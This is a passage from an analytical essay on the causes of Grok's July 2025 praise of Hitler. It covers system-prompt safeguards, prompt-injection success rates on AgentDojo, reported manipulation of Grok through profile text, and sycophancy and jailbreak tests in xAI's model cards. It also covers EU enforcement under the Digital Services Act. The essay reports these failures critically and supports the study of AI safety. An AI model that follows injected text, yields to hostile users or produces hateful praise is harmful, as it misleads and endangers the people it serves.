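xAI continued to put safeguards in the system prompt after July. The Grok 4 card describes explicit instructions there as the main protection against deception, political bias and similar tendencies, and the same prompt contains the policy on which requests to refuse. Another faulty update could therefore remove several protections at once.

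Text that reaches the model from outside can also override such instructions. The AgentDojo benchmark measures how often malicious text diverts a model from its assigned task. These attacks succeeded against Grok 4 in 2% of cases. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a rate between 1% and 5%, and its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports 33%. The test conditions may have changed between cards, and the benchmark involves tasks such as sending email, not posting on X. Still, a model that follows injected text in a third of tests would be poorly suited to reading strangers' profiles, and users reportedly manipulated Grok through profile text in August 2026.

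Giving rival models the complete input Grok received that night, which only xAI can provide, would show whether Grok praised Hitler mainly because of its instructions or its training. If the rivals also praised Hitler, the instructions would be the main cause, and if only Grok did, its training would be.

### When the developer wants fewer restrictions

Musk presented Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning. In the weeks before the failure, he promised to stop it "parroting legacy media", and Czopek reports that he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to train it on. A developer with these aims may see part of what other companies call safety as political bias and deliberately remove it.

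There are good arguments for looser filters. Toxicity classifiers wrongly flag text written in dialect, reclaimed slurs, neutral mentions of minorities and replies that argue against hate. A strict filter can therefore silence the people it is supposed to protect. It can also block honest questions about politics and religion, as the filter in Microsoft's Zo did.

Governments also disagree about what a chatbot may say. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's output after the authorities complained of insults to President Erdoğan, Atatürk and religious values, according to Malay Mail (2025). If xAI had applied that standard everywhere, Grok could not have repeated ordinary criticism of politicians.

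Developers can reduce political bias without tolerating hate speech because they can measure the two separately. xAI asks Grok pairs of mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. Another model compares the tone of the two answers and gives 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some and 1 for significant bias. Grok 4 averaged 0.36, and a developer can lower that score while still blocking praise for genocide.

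Asking the public for suppressed truths is less reliable. Replies to Musk's request included claims that second-hand smoke does not exist and that Michelle Obama is a man.

xAI's wish for fewer restrictions convincingly explains why it told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. But it can't fully explain Grok's praise of Hitler, which xAI evidently did not want, since it deleted the posts and apologised. More likely, the company loosened its instructions without testing what else they had been preventing. In February, someone at xAI had also restricted what Grok could say about Musk, which fits poorly with a wish for fewer restrictions.

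This explains little about the failures at the other companies, since Microsoft, Scatter Lab and Meta all tried to stop hateful replies. To establish the motive at xAI, outsiders would need internal records from before July. The cause was a disagreement about toxicity if staff proposed a hate-speech filter and managers rejected it as biased, but neglect if nobody proposed one.

### What the companies disclosed about testing

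xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after the antisemitic posts. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that it came without a system card. Safety researchers at competing companies objected. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek customarily publish such documents, as Futurism reported. Both critics work for rivals, but anyone can check whether a company has published a card.

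The July posts came from Grok 3, so the missing card did not cause the failure. The cards that xAI published later would not have exposed the problem either. For the Grok 4 card, the company sent the model thousands of requests for help with crimes, in six languages. Grok answered at most about 1% of them, even when the requests included attempts to get around its safeguards. This test measured whether the model would help with crimes, not whether it would praise Hitler, so a model could pass and still behave as Grok did on 8 July. According to the Grok 4.1 card, the test requests were also single messages, so the test left out long hostile conversations.

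xAI's test for sycophancy has a similar gap. It measures whether Grok gives a wrong answer to a factual question after the user suggests one, for example about which elements baking soda contains. Grok 4's rate was 7%. Agreeing with a wrong fact about chemistry is a different fault from agreeing with a bigot, and Musk's complaint that Grok was "too compliant" concerned the second.

A year later, the contents page of the Grok 4.6 model card had headings for child safety, weapons and self-harm but none for hate speech, though a general section on refusals may cover some of it. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* included an "Epistemic Bias" test, which is not among the Grok 4.6 headings.

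Other companies disclose more, but that does not prove they are safe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which compares the leading developers, concluded that even the strongest lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. A card is useful because outsiders can see which tests a company ran and ask about those it left out.

### What regulators required

Filters cost money and sometimes block harmless replies, while the embarrassment of a public failure usually fades within weeks. A company that expects no penalty may therefore accept the risk of failure. The history of Perspective offers some support for this view. Hartmann and colleagues attribute part of its early success to regulatory pressure, including Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017. The act required platforms to remove clearly illegal content, which gave them a reason to look for automated tools.

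The early cases are consistent with a lack of legal pressure to prevent toxic output. South Korea's privacy regulator punished Scatter Lab for its use of private messages, not for the hateful replies of its chatbot, Luda. But companies do not always need a legal duty to act, since Meta installed a filter for BlenderBot 3 although no law required one.

At least in the European Union, the law requires safeguards for Grok. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), very large platforms such as X must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including the spread of illegal content. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), X must also report on the risks of Grok's functions before deploying them if they have a critical impact on the platform's overall risk. The law lets the company choose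 its safeguards and does not require a classifier or set a maximum rate of toxic replies.

X does not seem to have done this for Grok. In RTÉ's *EU launches investigation into X's AI tool Grok*, a Commission spokesperson said that Grok was "nowhere" in X's risk reports, and officials said that X appeared to treat it as a separate entity. Vergnolle argues that treating Grok as separate is legally untenable, because it is either part of X's service or a system related to it. X's assessments also look optimistic about the dangers they do cover, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

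Enforcement was slow, and it turned to another subject:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 July 2025 | Poland asks the Commission to investigate Grok's antisemitic posts |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission confirms that it is in touch with X |
| 19 September 2025 | The Commission sends X questions about Grok, including the antisemitic posts |
| 5 December 2025 | The Commission fines X €120 million over deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data |
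| 26 January 2026 | The Commission opens a formal investigation of Grok after the scandal over sexual images |
| 3 December 2026 | The outcome is still pending |

*Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* (Agence Europe) reported Poland's request, and *EU Commission talking to X about Grok's antisemitic comments* (Euronews, 2025) reported the EU's first response. The Commission's full announcement of January 2026, reprinted by IT-Online, covers the September questions and the fine. It gives manipulated sexual images as its example of illegal content and mentions the antisemitic posts only as background. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is contesting the fine in court with the support of the US Justice Department. Seventeen months after Grok praised Hitler, the EU had imposed no penalty for it.

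Weak enforcement therefore explains Grok's failures better than an absence of rules does. A stricter regulator would still have to decide what to demand. The EU's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs, which took effect in December 2026, covers a specific kind of output. Hateful text is much harder to define, and a vague ban could encourage the over-blocking that supporters of looser filters fear.

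The risk reports give regulators limited help. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, point out that the reports do not establish whether a company keeps its users safe. In its latest report, X acknowledges that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly discusses images made elsewhere.

The DSA's strictest duties have also begun to apply directly to a chatbot. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI must now assess the service's risks every year. The threshold for these duties is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT has about 159 million. A start-up's chatbot with 750,000 users, as Lee Luda had, would not be subject to them.

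Whether such duties change what companies do is still uncertain. A senior EU official told RTÉ that X would probably have made none of its recent changes to Grok without the Commission's pressure. But officials have an interest in crediting the Commission, and those changes followed the scandal over images, not hate speech. Researchers could get better evidence by sending the same hostile prompts to ChatGPT and to a similar chatbot below the threshold, before and after ChatGPT's first risk assessment. If only ChatGPT improved, and it did so in the areas the assessment covered, the legal duty would be the most likely cause.
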